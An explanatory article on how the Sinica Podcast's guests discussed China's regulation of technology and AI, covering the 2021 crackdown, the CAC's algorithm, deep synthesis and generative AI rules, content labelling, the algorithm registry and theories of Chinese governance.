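# The Sinica Podcast on China's AI rules and approach to governance

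## The podcast and its early episodes on Chinese technology regulation

The Sinica Podcast is a weekly English-language interview programme on current affairs in China. Kaiser Kuo, an American writer and musician, hosts it from Chapel Hill, North Carolina. He and the editor Jeremy Goldkorn started it in Beijing in April 2010, and it has published more than 500 episodes, according to Georgetown University's *Kaiser Kuo*. Most have nothing to do with artificial intelligence, but since 2023 several guests have explained how the Chinese government regulates it. Those conversations grew out of episodes in 2021 and 2022 about Beijing's crackdown on Chinese internet companies.

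### History and editorial stance

In *A conversation with Kaiser Kuo (Sinica, SupChina)* (Di Benedetto, 2020), Kuo said that he and Goldkorn were comparing favourite podcasts over beers when they began asking about podcasts on China and decided to make one. David Lancashire, whose small company taught Chinese by podcast, supplied the studio in the hope that listeners would also want lessons. The first recording, on 1 April 2010, was about Google's withdrawal from China.

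Kuo had played lead guitar in Tang Dynasty, a Chinese heavy metal band, and then reported on technology. From 2010 to 2016 he was director of international communications at Baidu, China's leading search engine. For the show's first six years, then, its host spoke for a company supervised by China's internet regulators, which is relevant when he discusses regulation. He also remembers more of this history than most interviewers. When the state's plan to take token 1% stakes in social media companies came up in 2021, he recalled that the idea was already circulating when he worked at Baidu.

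SupChina, a New York startup, bought the podcast in 2016. The company renamed itself The China Project in 2022 and closed in November 2023 for lack of money. The Center for East Asian Studies at the University of Wisconsin-Madison then agreed to fund the show for at least another year, according to its announcement, *CEAS Helps Sinica Bring “More Light and Less Heat” to Conversations* (2024). The announcement also reports that Kuo doubted he could have revived the show without this support, and that it has about a million listeners a year. Episodes are free, and paying subscribers fund part of the budget.

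In the spoken introduction, Kuo promises to "shed more light and bring less heat" when discussing China. His complaint about Western coverage was structural, and he told Di Benedetto that he did not think the reporters were dishonest or incapable. News is about the extraordinary. An American who reads about disasters at home in the *New York Times* corrects for that because she can see what ordinary life there is like, but a reader with no other knowledge of China can't. Kuo's remedy is "cognitive empathy", by which he means learning enough about another country's history, values and assumptions to work out how the world looks from there.

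In practice this favours guests who read Chinese documents for a living, such as legal translators, economists, political scientists and former diplomats. It also gives serving Chinese officials a long hearing. In September 2022 Kuo interviewed Xu Xueyuan, then the second-ranking diplomat at the Chinese embassy in Washington. According to the show notes in Play Podcasts' *Sinica Podcast*, her team asked for the questions in advance, accepted all of them, and suggested only that Kuo merge two. In answer to expected complaints that Kuo was too gentle or too forceful, the notes state that Sinica "is not a 'gotcha' show and never has been", and that a ranking diplomat's views are worth hearing.

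The show's publisher, The China Project, faced harsher accusations. When Goldkorn announced its closure, he wrote that people in both the United States and China had repeatedly accused it of working for the other country's government, and that the legal cost of defending itself was one reason it was closing.

### The regulator and its rules

The most important agency here is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. It is both a government body and a Communist Party body, because the same office also serves as staff to the Party's cyberspace commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The CAC began by supervising online content, and it wrote most of China's AI rules.

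Those rules rank below laws. The national legislature (the National People's Congress) and its Standing Committee pass laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues regulations under them. One level further down, ministries and agencies like the CAC issue "provisions" or "measures", which fill in the details of what the higher texts require. Both bind companies, but they may not contradict a law, and an agency can impose only modest penalties on its own authority. The advantage of provisions and measures is that an agency can write, issue and replace them in months.

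The agency normally publishes a draft before it issues a rule. It takes written comments for about a month and then settles on a final text, which can differ a good deal from the draft. The draft is not binding. The word "interim" in a title means that the agency expects to revisit the rule.

The CAC has put three main AI rules through this process and issued the final versions jointly with other ministries. One covers recommendation algorithms, the software that uses data from many users to choose what each user is shown or assigned. Another covers deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for text, images, sound or video that algorithms make or alter, including deepfakes. The latest covers generative AI services open to the public.

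| Rule | Draft for comment | Final text | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | December 2021 | 1 March 2022 |
| Deep synthesis | January 2022 | November 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
| Generative AI (interim) | April 2023 | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 |

### One programme or many?

The recommendation algorithm draft came out during a much broader regulatory crackdown. In late 2020 Beijing had halted the stock market listing of Ant, the financial affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. Over the following year regulators fined Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan, removed the ride-hailing app Didi from app stores, shut down much of the private tutoring business and limited children's online gaming to about three hours a week. The China Project counted at least 17 areas under scrutiny at the same time and coined the term "Red New Deal" for the whole campaign.

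*What's the deal with the Red New Deal?*, the published summary of the Sinica Podcast episode of 16 September 2021, offered two possible explanations for China's regulatory moves: they were a single programme to remake the economy and society, or separate agencies had happened to act at the same time. The guests were Lizzi Lee, an economist turned journalist, and Jude Blanchette, who studied Chinese politics at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Both leaned towards the second explanation.

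In The China Project's transcript *Red New Deal or Raw New Deal?*, Lee argued that looking for a common denominator leads to something like "control", which is true but explains very little. She preferred to examine each case separately. Stopping Ant's listing, she said, was about monetary control. The Didi case was muddled. The CAC had been fighting the Ministry of Public Security for years over who ran cybersecurity reviews, and the new Data Security Law was not yet in force. As Lee understood it from press reports and people close to the company, the CAC proposed that Didi review itself before listing in New York, and Didi mistook this requirement for a suggestion.

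She attributed the clumsiness to weak agencies that had suddenly gained real power and were still learning to use it. In 2015, for example, a market regulator reported that many goods on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao were fake. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, flew to Beijing to see the agency's head, and the report disappeared from the agency's website later that day. Lee thought everything happened at once because the pandemic had delayed a year's worth of rules that would slow growth, and the backlog was now clearing.

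Blanchette agreed about the lost year but didn't think it was enough of an explanation. He said rules delayed for a year should have been better prepared, and the CAC and the market regulator were clearly moving faster than the industry ministry. He also pointed to the Party congress due in late 2022, since the economist Barry Naughton had told him that big shifts often happen about a year before a congress. Blanchette thought Xi had a direction in mind but probably no detailed plan beyond the next three or four years.

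Both guests were skeptical of a grander theory. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, had just given a speech arguing that a "red thread" connected the measures, a shift from the private sector towards the state. Lee asked what evidence would count against this theory. Blanchette said that state industrial policy and Party control had been the trend since about 2015, so they could hardly explain what was new in 2021.

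Two months later, Lee and Blanchette had both changed their views. In The China Project's *An economy reforged* (2021), recorded on 10 November, Lee admitted that she had focused on details and missed the larger pattern, at least on the social campaigns. In the meantime, the Party journal *Qiushi* had published a speech by Xi that linked "common prosperity", his slogan for a more equal distribution of wealth, to hard work and to the evil of young people "lying flat". Lee now also thought the timing made sense, because the rebound from the pandemic was adding perhaps two or three percentage points to growth, so painful measures would do less harm than in an ordinary year. Blanchette went further, saying that "Red New Deal" understated the change, which he compared to the market turn of 1992. He still excluded Didi from the pattern.

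The reversal deserves some caution because Xi's own presentation of the campaign was part of what changed their minds. A leader's speech after the fact is better evidence of how he wants people to see a set of decisions than of why each agency made them. Blanchette also had firmer evidence, which was that Beijing was at last accepting real pain in the property market. For understanding the AI rules, though, the Didi story is probably the most useful part of either episode. It shows the CAC as an ambitious agency with rivals and poor communication, and Lee still advised learning what each regulator does before drawing conclusions about "the Party".

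In the September conversation, Kuo also asked about a paper by Angela Huyue Zhang, then at the University of Hong Kong, on why Chinese regulation arrives so suddenly and heavily. Lee answered that officials work by trial and error, acting against one problem, watching how the industry reacts, and deciding what to do next. She was not sure whether this reflected a lack of deliberation or a deliberate choice to ignore investors.

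Dan Wang, a technology analyst who spoke from Shanghai in January 2022, thought the argument over motives was a false choice. In The China Project's *Urban design, ‘cultural stunting,’ and tech regulation in China* he separated three strands of the crackdown:

- a technocratic one, which dealt with privacy, the treatment of smaller firms, and the use of data and algorithms, and which differed from American and European debates mainly in its speed
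- a desire for direct political control over companies that had grown too large
- an attempt to push talent and money out of finance and consumer internet services and into manufacturing, more on the German model than the American

Wang's account allows both a sympathetic and a suspicious reading. In the September episode, Goldkorn had likewise asked listeners to see Xi as a ruthless leader whose government was also pursuing social goods. The recommendation algorithm rules fit both readings well, since they protect delivery workers from punishing schedules and also require platforms to promote "mainstream" values. Wang also objected to the phrase "tech crackdown", because Beijing was targeting consumer internet companies but still wanted semiconductors, robots and aircraft. He conceded that friends in tutoring and ride-hailing were badly shaken and had no idea whether the government might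 outlaw their next venture. He thought the programmers would probably find work in the favoured industries.

### Misreadings of Chinese law

In The China Project's *How China’s laws and social credit system actually work* (2022), Kuo asked Jeremy Daum why anyone should read the rules if the Party can do as it likes. Daum is a legal scholar at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center who founded China Law Translate, a website where volunteers translate Chinese legal texts into English. He answered that if law is merely what the Party wants, then the laws are a good place to find out what that is. Ministries work through five-year plans and publish a great deal, and people who follow the documents are less often surprised.

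Kuo raised the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang as an objection. Daum replied that the published regulations there had signalled the policy. They listed supposed signs of extremism, such as abnormally long beards, that could apply to almost any religious person. No law authorised the detentions, and when outsiders said so, officials revised the documents. Daum called the revision inadequate. The example both supports and weakens his larger claim, because the texts were a good guide to the state's intentions but did nothing to stop it from locking people up.

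He viewed China's technology regulation more favourably than Kuo's American listeners may have expected. He said China had moved early on privacy and algorithms, whereas the United States let companies push ahead and set limits afterwards. The Party would always rein in a threat to itself, he said, but the privacy rules were also meant to protect privacy. He did not recommend copying them, but a foreign law is useful because it forces people to say what they would do differently.

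The longest part of the conversation was about China's social credit system. Daum had looked for a back door for punishing people without a trial, but he found a system for sharing regulatory records, mainly about businesses. If a company breaks food safety law, other agencies and usually the public can see that, and inspectors watch it more closely. Many people outside China believe the system gives every citizen a score based on purchases, friends and opinions. A single score would be useless for this purpose, because a diner who checks a restaurant's hygiene grade wants to know about the kitchen, not the chef's personal life.

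The myth had real sources. The central bank had asked eight companies to experiment with ways of judging borrowers with no credit history, and an Alibaba affiliate advertised its version, Sesame Credit, as a measure of trustworthiness. Daum described Sesame Credit as a loyalty programme with "amazing swagger". Some local governments did run points schemes, but the central authorities ruled that nobody could be punished on the basis of a score alone. Asia Society's *Social Credit Scores in a Low-Trust Society* describes an earlier live recording in which Kuo discussed the subject with Rogier Creemers, a Leiden University scholar who translates Chinese technology policy, and the social media analyst Manya Koetse.

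Europeans drafting rules on artificial intelligence had told Daum that citizen scoring "like China's" was one of the two things everyone was certain they wanted to ban. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits social scoring. A United Nations text on AI ethics took a similar position, and China signed it without apparent discomfort because its officials did not think the description applied to them.

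### The missing episode on algorithms

The algorithm rules barely come up in these episodes. Goldkorn mentioned in September 2021 that algorithms and artificial intelligence "seem to be coming in for some scrutiny", about two weeks after the CAC had published its draft, but the conversation moved on. Wang and Daum each mentioned algorithms briefly. Play Podcasts lists every episode from July 2021 to early April 2022, when the CAC published the draft and final text and the rules took effect, and none is about them. The show also had no episode on deep synthesis between late September 2022 and mid-March 2023, when the CAC issued that rule and it took effect. The show explained both only in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject hard to avoid.

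Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has traced how Chinese officials and scholars shaped these rules. His work came up on Sinica in 2023 and again in 2026, but he was not a guest in any episode from either period. He discussed the rules on other podcasts.

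## The draft generative AI rules of 2023 and what became of them

On 11 April 2023 the CAC invited comments on draft measures for generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound, video or code. Later that month Kuo discussed the draft with Jeremy Daum, who had already translated it, and Kendra Schaefer, the technology specialist at Trivium, a Beijing consultancy that tracks Chinese policy. The conversation, which The China Project published in full as *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*, also covered the two earlier AI rules.

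Both guests said ChatGPT's release in November 2022 shocked China, which had assumed it was ahead in AI. When state media hailed a chatbot from Fudan University as China's answer to ChatGPT, its makers asked everyone to calm down, saying they were a tiny team and perhaps 70% of the way there. Schaefer's firm was still on the waiting list for Baidu's Ernie Bot.

### Three rules in three years

Schaefer began with recommendation algorithms, which most people associate with shopping suggestions and social media feeds. She said the CAC had looked at what the software does rather than where a company uses it. Delivery platforms run the same kind of software on constantly updated data from their drivers. If one driver finishes a trip in 15 minutes by running several red lights, the algorithm sets 15 minutes as the expected time for the next driver, which can push drivers to break the law without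 anyone at the company telling them to.

The rule is as broad as Schaefer said. According to *What to Know About China's New AI Regulations* (Schildkraut and Zhang, 2023), it applies to algorithms that personalise, rank or filter information and those that dispatch service providers. But its breadth may have less to do with a theory of algorithms than she suggested. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the rule to 2017, when the Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because algorithms were deciding what people read. Protection for delivery workers came later, after journalists and academics had documented their conditions and the public was angry. Officials added clauses on price discrimination and unfair competition during the crackdown of 2021. On this account, the rule is broad because separate grievances involved the same kind of software.

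The final version requires platforms to promote "mainstream" values by manually intervening in lists of trending topics. It also lets users turn recommendations off, delete the tags platforms attach to them, and ask for an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their interests.

Deepfakes prompted the next rule. Schaefer illustrated officials' worries with the example of a fake video of Xi Jinping singing the American national anthem, and she also mentioned false news and revenge pornography. Sheehan found that the technology company Tencent had popularised "deep synthesis" as a less alarming name for the technique. The rule requires real-name registration, and platforms must prompt users to get consent from anyone whose personal information they edit. It again went beyond the original worry, covering text and chatbots as well. The CAC finalised it on 25 November 2022, five days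 before ChatGPT came out.

Daum saw hardly any difference between the definitions of deep synthesis and generative AI, and was surprised to see an update within months. Schaefer attributed the new draft to the need to address training data, the material from which a model learns, which the deep synthesis rule had not covered. She said ChatGPT clearly fell under that earlier rule, but officials wanted to emphasize this and add requirements.

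### Visible and hidden labels

The draft kept the deep synthesis rule's requirement to label machine-made content. Daum pointed out that this requirement covers two kinds of label. A visible label warns viewers or readers that a machine made the image or text. A technical label, which most users never see, is a mark in the underlying data that lets the authorities trace the content to the tool that produced it.

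Schaefer connected the hidden label to an old principle of Chinese internet regulation, that someone should be responsible for everything online. People need a national ID to get a phone number and a phone number to open an account, and even a networked car has a chip registered to its owner. Daum added that people can usually still post under an alias. He compared the system to street cameras, which nobody has to watch all the time as long as there is a record to check when something goes wrong.

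Schaefer said that a chatbot can display a visible label beside its answer, but a user who copies the answer into another program leaves the label behind. Daum wondered whether he would be liable for removing a label he had never known about if he reposted text that she had pasted from a chatbot. The draft was also vague about text. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) noted that the draft's labelling clause named images and videos but, unlike the deep synthesis rule, did not expressly mention text.

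The CAC answered much of this in labelling measures that took effect on 1 September 2025. The translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) sets out these duties:

- Services that generate content must put a visible or audible label on text, sound, images, video and virtual scenes where the deep synthesis rule requires one. Files that users download or export must keep it.
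- They must also write a hidden label into the file's metadata, the descriptive information in its header, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.
- Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing, they must mark the content as possibly AI-generated when the uploader says so, or as suspected when they detect other traces.
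- Users must declare AI content when they publish it, and nobody may "maliciously" delete, alter, forge or conceal a label. The adverb probably protects the innocent reposter in Daum's example.

A mandatory national standard fixes the format of AI labels, down to a superscript "AI" in text or a rhythmic signal in audio, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025).

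Copied text can still lose its label. A provider may put the notice inside the text, beside it or elsewhere in the interface. If the notice is outside the text, Schaefer's objection holds for anyone who copies a paragraph by hand. Plain text also has no file header to carry the hidden label. The measures let a provider supply output without a visible label to users who ask for it, if the service agreement makes those users responsible for labelling and the provider keeps logs for at least six months. This exception fits Schaefer's reading, since it relaxes the warning to the public but preserves the record.

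The warning matters to ordinary people. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) describes a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou who posted an AI-made video of his "new Maybach" a month before the rules took effect. He received many congratulations and requests for loans.

Compliance has been patchy. Nearly eight months after the rules took effect, the CAC ordered ByteDance to fix labelling on the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI, according to Reuters' *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026). That September the agency publicised the case of a Sichuan company whose chatbot and image generator ran inside WeChat. HexCode reported in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (2026) that the product had no visible or hidden labels and none on exported files, and that regulators ordered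 it offline.

### The training data clause

The draft's most contentious clause was Article 7, which required a company to be able to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of its training data (*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023). Article 4 required everything the model generated to be true and accurate.

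Schaefer called the data requirement "the kicker". Simplifying, she said OpenAI had fed its model the internet, which is full of material that is neither accurate nor objective. A company that took the clause literally could not train a model that way. It was also unclear who would decide what counted as authentic. Kuo suggested that it would be whatever the Party says, but Daum thought the problem was more fundamental than politics. He gave the example of an old painting of a unicorn. The content is false because unicorns don't exist, yet a digital copy may reproduce the painting accurately. Fiction raises the same problem. A model needs to learn from both, and a truth requirement can't sensibly be applied to either.

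Daum found the copyright clause just as bad. It banned training data containing content that infringes intellectual property rights but didn't say what infringes, which made it circular. Copyright isn't absolute, and whether training a model on a protected work infringes the owner's rights is an open question everywhere. The answer might depend on what the model produces and whether it competes with the original. Daum had similar doubts about personal information, asking whether a street photograph would need the consent of every passer-by in the background.

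Kuo said that American companies let their models learn from messy data and then use human feedback to train them away from racist or obscene answers, and that he had seen ChatGPT improve within months. He asked whether Chinese companies could do the same with stricter limits. Schaefer said it depended on whether regulators would let companies make mistakes in public. Article 15 of the draft required a provider that discovered forbidden output to filter it and, within three months, to retrain the model or take similar steps to prevent it from recurring. The draft therefore allowed for some mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with its flat requirement that output be true.

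### Real protections and their limits

Kuo asked how much of the draft was about censorship. Daum replied that censorship was part of it, but that China was mainly extending its existing rules on data and content to a new technology. He counted five concerns in the draft: content control, discrimination, intellectual property, misinformation, and privacy. Only content control takes a distinctly Chinese form. Schaefer said almost all Chinese internet policy mixes "a little bit of sweet and a little bit of sour", and that foreigners notice the censorship and then dismiss the consumer protection as fake.

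She argued from incentives that the protection should be taken seriously. In Europe, she said, privacy law protects a person's data from everyone who might want it, including the government. In China, the government and the citizen together protect the data from hackers, marketers and companies. Because the state has largely exempted itself from the rules, it loses nothing by enforcing them against business. Schaefer called this a "wild oversimplification", but later cases fit it. HexCode describes a property company in Chongqing that installed more than ten cameras, stored over 5,000 customers' facial data without separate consent and used it for marketing. Regulators fined the company. Such cases show enforcement against companies, though the CAC chooses which ones to publicise, and they provide no evidence about protection from the state.

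Sheehan agreed that the protections were meant seriously, because the scholars and officials behind them worry about the same social effects as their counterparts abroad. But he said more bluntly than Daum that control of information comes first and the other priorities have to accommodate it.

The guests were harsh about the United States. Daum, who had contrasted the two countries' approaches on the show the year before, added that when companies regulate themselves, standards can vanish with a change of owner. Twitter had decent community guidelines, but under new management the content it had worked to remove came back. Schaefer called the lack of an effective federal privacy law "outrageous" and said that, on paper, Chinese internet users had far more privacy protection than Americans. "On paper" is an important qualification. Her comparison is persuasive for data that companies hold,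 but not for legal protection against the government, since by her own account Chinese law offers little of it.

### "Fail fast and often"

Schaefer thought Chinese regulators behaved a little like startups because, in a one-party system, they can issue a broad or unfinished rule, see what goes wrong and revise it without another legislative fight. Daum thought Bill Clinton had been right to compare controlling the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall, a remark people now quote to mock him. In his account, livestreaming, comment sections, algorithms and now chatbots had each escaped existing controls, and each time the government had responded with new ones. He called the draft a "band aid", in contrast to long-term plans such as a national network of shared computing centres.

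Sheehan also describes the rules as iterative, but his history shows that only the last stage is fast. The final recommendation rule came four years after the attack on ByteDance's apps. The Party's central leadership called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2020, well before the CAC published a draft rule on either. Of the three rules, only the generative AI measures went from trigger to final text in under a year.

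Sheehan also describes more fully the arguments that a one-party system supposedly avoids in Schaefer's account. In his "policy funnel", a real-world event creates a problem and Party ideology defines it. Scholars, journalists and company lobbyists then debate solutions, and rival ministries turn some of them into rules. The process often moves back and forth between these stages. Sheehan saw no sign that Xi had managed the AI rules personally, and he found the public debate unusually lively. Officials were learning as they went, and at early meetings CAC staff reportedly understood so little of the technology that company representatives resorted to metaphors to explain it.

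Sheehan expected these narrow rules to lead to a national AI law, perhaps with a draft in late 2023 or 2024, but China has continued to regulate AI piecemeal since then. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* reports a general clause on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law from January 2026 and a CAC draft on digital avatars that April.

### What changed between April and July

Daum and Schaefer both thought the training data requirement was unworkable. Schaefer predicted that companies would tell the CAC "you guys are going to kill us". He also predicted that comparing the draft with the final text would show what the companies had complained about. The CAC and six other agencies issued the interim measures in July 2023. The table compares Huang and colleagues' translation of the draft with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence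 Services* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | July interim measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to increase them |
| Copyright | Data may not contain infringing content | Provider may not infringe rights that others lawfully hold |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
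| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only |
| Security assessment | All services to the public | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Liability | Provider responsible as producer of the generated content | Provider responsible as producer of "online information content" |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities |
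| Profiling of users | Banned | No express ban |
| Fines set by the measures | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The most important change concerns training data. Sun and Zeng describe it in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* as a move from a duty to achieve a result to a duty to make an effort. A company that trained on the open web could never have met the draft's standard, but it can meet the new one by showing that it filtered and checked its data. The copyright clause is as circular as before. A group of legal scholars later proposed an AI law that would permit training on copyrighted material in most cases, but that was only a suggestion to legislators.

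The interim measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This was partly a clarification, because the draft's Chinese wording can also be read as covering only providers that serve the public. The CAC also closed a gap by providing for technical measures, which in practice means blocking, against foreign services that break the rules.

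Companies gained much less on liability. The draft had made them responsible for whatever their models produced, even if they merely supplied a model for others to build on. The interim measures still treat providers as producers of the content, including those that offer models through programming interfaces. The new wording comes from a 2019 CAC rule, but Sun and Zeng consider its application to chatbots unclear because users prompt the content. The measures also require service agreements with users, but a provider can't use these to avoid its own responsibility. In one of the cases from September 2026, regulators warned a Jiangsu company that only resold access to other firms' models, because it had skipped the security assessment.

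Sun and Zeng name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and several others among those whose feedback appears to have influenced the text. That is plausible, but Schaefer's method of inferring complaints from revisions can't separate lobbying by companies from pressure inside the government. The six agencies that joined the CAC included the science and industry ministries and the state economic planner, which all want a strong AI industry. Comments closed on 10 May and the CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, which suggests that it had expected the objections or already heard most of them. Companies and friendly ministries were probably pressing for similar changes.

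The final rules kept the requirement to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and added harm to the nation's image to the list of forbidden content. But they weakened consumer protections by dropping the explicit ban on building profiles of users from what they type and by narrowing the duty to prevent overreliance or addiction from all users to minors. This complicates Schaefer's claim that the state has every incentive to protect consumers from companies, because Beijing gave up some protections that threatened an industry it wanted.

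### The forecast of narrow business uses

Schaefer also predicted, more tentatively, that if training data had to be beyond reproach, Chinese companies would at first confine generative AI to specific business tasks. A carmaker, for example, knows where its customer data came from and can show regulators a limited use for it. Kuo quoted a similar argument from Rogier Creemers of Leiden, who had said that people don't usually ask their toaster for political opinions. Kuo found it absurd to build an enormous neural network for such small jobs. Daum disagreed with the forecast, arguing that people wanted AI-generated content, so it would keep appearing all over Chinese social media.

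Daum soon turned out to be right. By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the interim measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly received approval to offer generative AI to the public, according to Sun and Zeng. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) covers a two-month period in late 2025 in which the CAC announced 73 more registered services. ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and the Ernie Bot that Schaefer had been waiting for are all general-purpose chatbots for consumers. Schaefer had said that the outcome depended on the final text, and had predicted more confidently that the CAC would revise the draft. It did, which removed the main reason for her other forecast.

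Daum had also predicted that officials would let a great deal of this content pass and act when something caused real trouble, because Chinese speech rules, he said, are mostly aimed at disturbances. Officials would keep a "shotgun ready", which would make everyone more careful. Enforcement has been more systematic than he predicted. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports a national campaign against false information, impersonation, vulgar or violent material and harm to minors. By early September 2026, regulators had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts, and the big platforms had expanded their automated detection of faked faces and cloned voices.

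## How China regulates AI, compared with the United States and the European Union

In 2023 Kendra Schaefer had to guess how strictly the CAC would apply its generative AI rules. By June 2025, when she presented her study of the algorithm registry in Sinica Podcast's *Seeking the Next DeepSeek* (2025), she could count what the CAC had approved. Two episodes from the summer of 2026 presented general theories of Chinese regulation, one by a scholar who advises the Chinese government and the other by two professors who work abroad.

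### The algorithm registry

A company must file an AI tool with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering it to the Chinese public if the tool could influence opinion. It must show how the product avoids 31 categories of risk, including age and gender discrimination, psychological harm and violations of "core socialist values", according to *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*. A Shanghai company, for example, applies to the CAC's Shanghai office, which forwards the file to the central office for a final decision. Only approved tools appear in the public registry.

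The word "registry" understates what China requires of generative AI services. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, called the assessment a licensing requirement and said no other country had one for such services. Applications that only call a model already on file go through local regulators instead. In 2025 the CAC completed 446 national filings and local offices registered another 330 applications of this kind, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

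*Seeking the next DeepSeek*, Schaefer's paper for Trivium China, combines two CAC lists, an older one for deep synthesis and a newer one for generative AI services. By April 2025, the lists held 3,739 tools from roughly 2,000 companies, and the CAC was approving 250 to 300 more tools each month.

| Registered tools, April 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis list | 3,234 | 86% |
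| Generative AI services list | 505 | 14% |
| Sector: images, sound and video | 1,114 | 30% |
| Sector: general-purpose | 939 | 25% |
| Sector: education | 222 | 6% |
| Sector: health | 203 | 5% |
| Region: Beijing | 1,060 | 28% |
| Region: Guangdong | 735 | 20% |
| Region: Shanghai | 616 | 16% |
| Owner with ties to the state | 834 | 22% |
| Owner a foreign multinational | 19 | 0.5% |

The CAC also separates tools that a company offers to other developers from consumer tools, which often run on someone else's model. Schaefer used this distinction as a rough test of which companies were doing serious technical work. Applying it left 1,104 tools from about 650 companies.

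In education, tutoring companies that the government had nearly put out of business in 2021 were coming back as AI companies. Some of their registered tools taught English, which private schools could hardly do any more. In health, almost all the big technology companies were competing with each other. Agriculture had only 11 tools, which surprised her given the size of the market.

The state's share depends on how Schaefer classified owners. She counted an owner as state-affiliated even if a public fund held only a small stake, but classed Huawei and ByteDance as private, which she knew some people would dispute. She found that most state-owned companies served more as customers and test sites than as inventors. The oil company PetroChina, for example, built its model with help from China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek. State research laboratories were doing more original work.

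These numbers don't measure quality. Alibaba had 66 registered tools, while DeepSeek, whose model had drawn worldwide attention that January, had three. Schaefer suspected that most of the 971 tools described as "large models" were lightly adapted copies of a few leading ones. She used DeepSeek's model to assign the sectors and checked a sample of 500, so the sector counts are approximate. The public record lists approved tools with brief descriptions but omits rejected applications, test results and numbers of users, so researchers can't use it to work out how often the CAC rejects applications, or why.

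The registry has kept growing. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 and described China's AI industry as a free-for-all, although others had seen a central plan. The registry supports the view that there are many competitors, but it is much weaker evidence that they compete freely, because every one of them needed the CAC's approval first.

### Agile governance

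Xue Lan is dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University in Beijing and chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, so he helped design the approach he defends. In *Agile Governance*, he spoke to Kuo at the World Economic Forum's June 2026 meeting in Dalian, China, about the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules for it. Kuo gave the example of cars, which were on the roads before there were speed limits or driving licences.

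Xue thought AI was harder to regulate than biotechnology or robotics because new frontier models sometimes appear within weeks of each other and the technology affects nearly every part of the economy at once. Regulators normally gather all the evidence, try to close every gap, consult experts and those affected, and then issue a precise and comprehensive rule. With AI, the technology has changed by the time they finish. Xue concluded that regulators have to move quickly, give up on being comprehensive and right about everything, and stop treating companies as adversaries. The episode's published summary adds a preference for light-touch tools.

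China's cybersecurity standards committee included agile governance among the principles of an AI safety framework it released in September 2024. Xue's institute, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, has also practised the partnership he recommends by writing a joint paper with Alibaba, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, on global AI governance and China's approach to it. Companies know things about their models that officials don't, which is a good reason to work with them. But Alibaba, which has the most entries in Schaefer's registry, was also helping to write proposals for how governments should regulate it.

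Xue (2026), in *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, a speech published in July, argues for regulation on somewhat different grounds, saying that wider use of AI depends on supporting institutions. He compares AI to cars, which remained toys for the rich until societies built roads, petrol stations, insurance, licences and traffic law around them. He says AI is at a similar stage, and that in most industries the results have fallen well short of expectations. The institutions it needs include clear rules on data ownership and liability, independent audits, certification, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision.

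This fits awkwardly with the argument he made to Kuo, because speed and tolerance for gaps suit labelling rules much better than liability rules. A regulator can revise a labelling rule every year without much harm, but a hospital or insurer deciding whether to rely on an AI diagnosis needs a lasting answer about who will pay for a mistake.

In a *People's Daily* interview translated by Pekingnology (2026), Xue acknowledged that governance tends to lag because lawmaking has to be rigorous and deliberate. He said China's strength is that it brings in rules quickly when a problem emerges. This approach works if early problems are small enough to learn from. For new risks from AI, he recommended preparing in advance, since past experience would be no guide.

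### The platform state

In 2021, Kuo asked about Angela Zhang's work on why Chinese regulation arrives so suddenly. Zhang, who now teaches law at the University of Southern California, came on the show in 2026 with her husband, Alex Yang, who studies supply chains at London Business School. In Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*, published that July, they compared the Chinese government to a platform company like Apple or Nvidia.

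Zhang and Yang wanted to explain why China dominates solar panels, batteries and electric cars even though most of the leading companies are private and many barely make money. They compared the Chinese state to Uber, which doesn't own the cars on its platform but sets the terms on which drivers and passengers meet, and gains as more of them join. They argued that the state sets standards and lets private companies compete, rather than owning the factories as a central planner would. The whole system benefits from lower costs and better supply chains, even if few companies earn much. China now has more than 140 makers of humanoid robots. More than 400 electric car makers have left the market since 2018, and if robots follow the same pattern, most of the robot makers will fail too.

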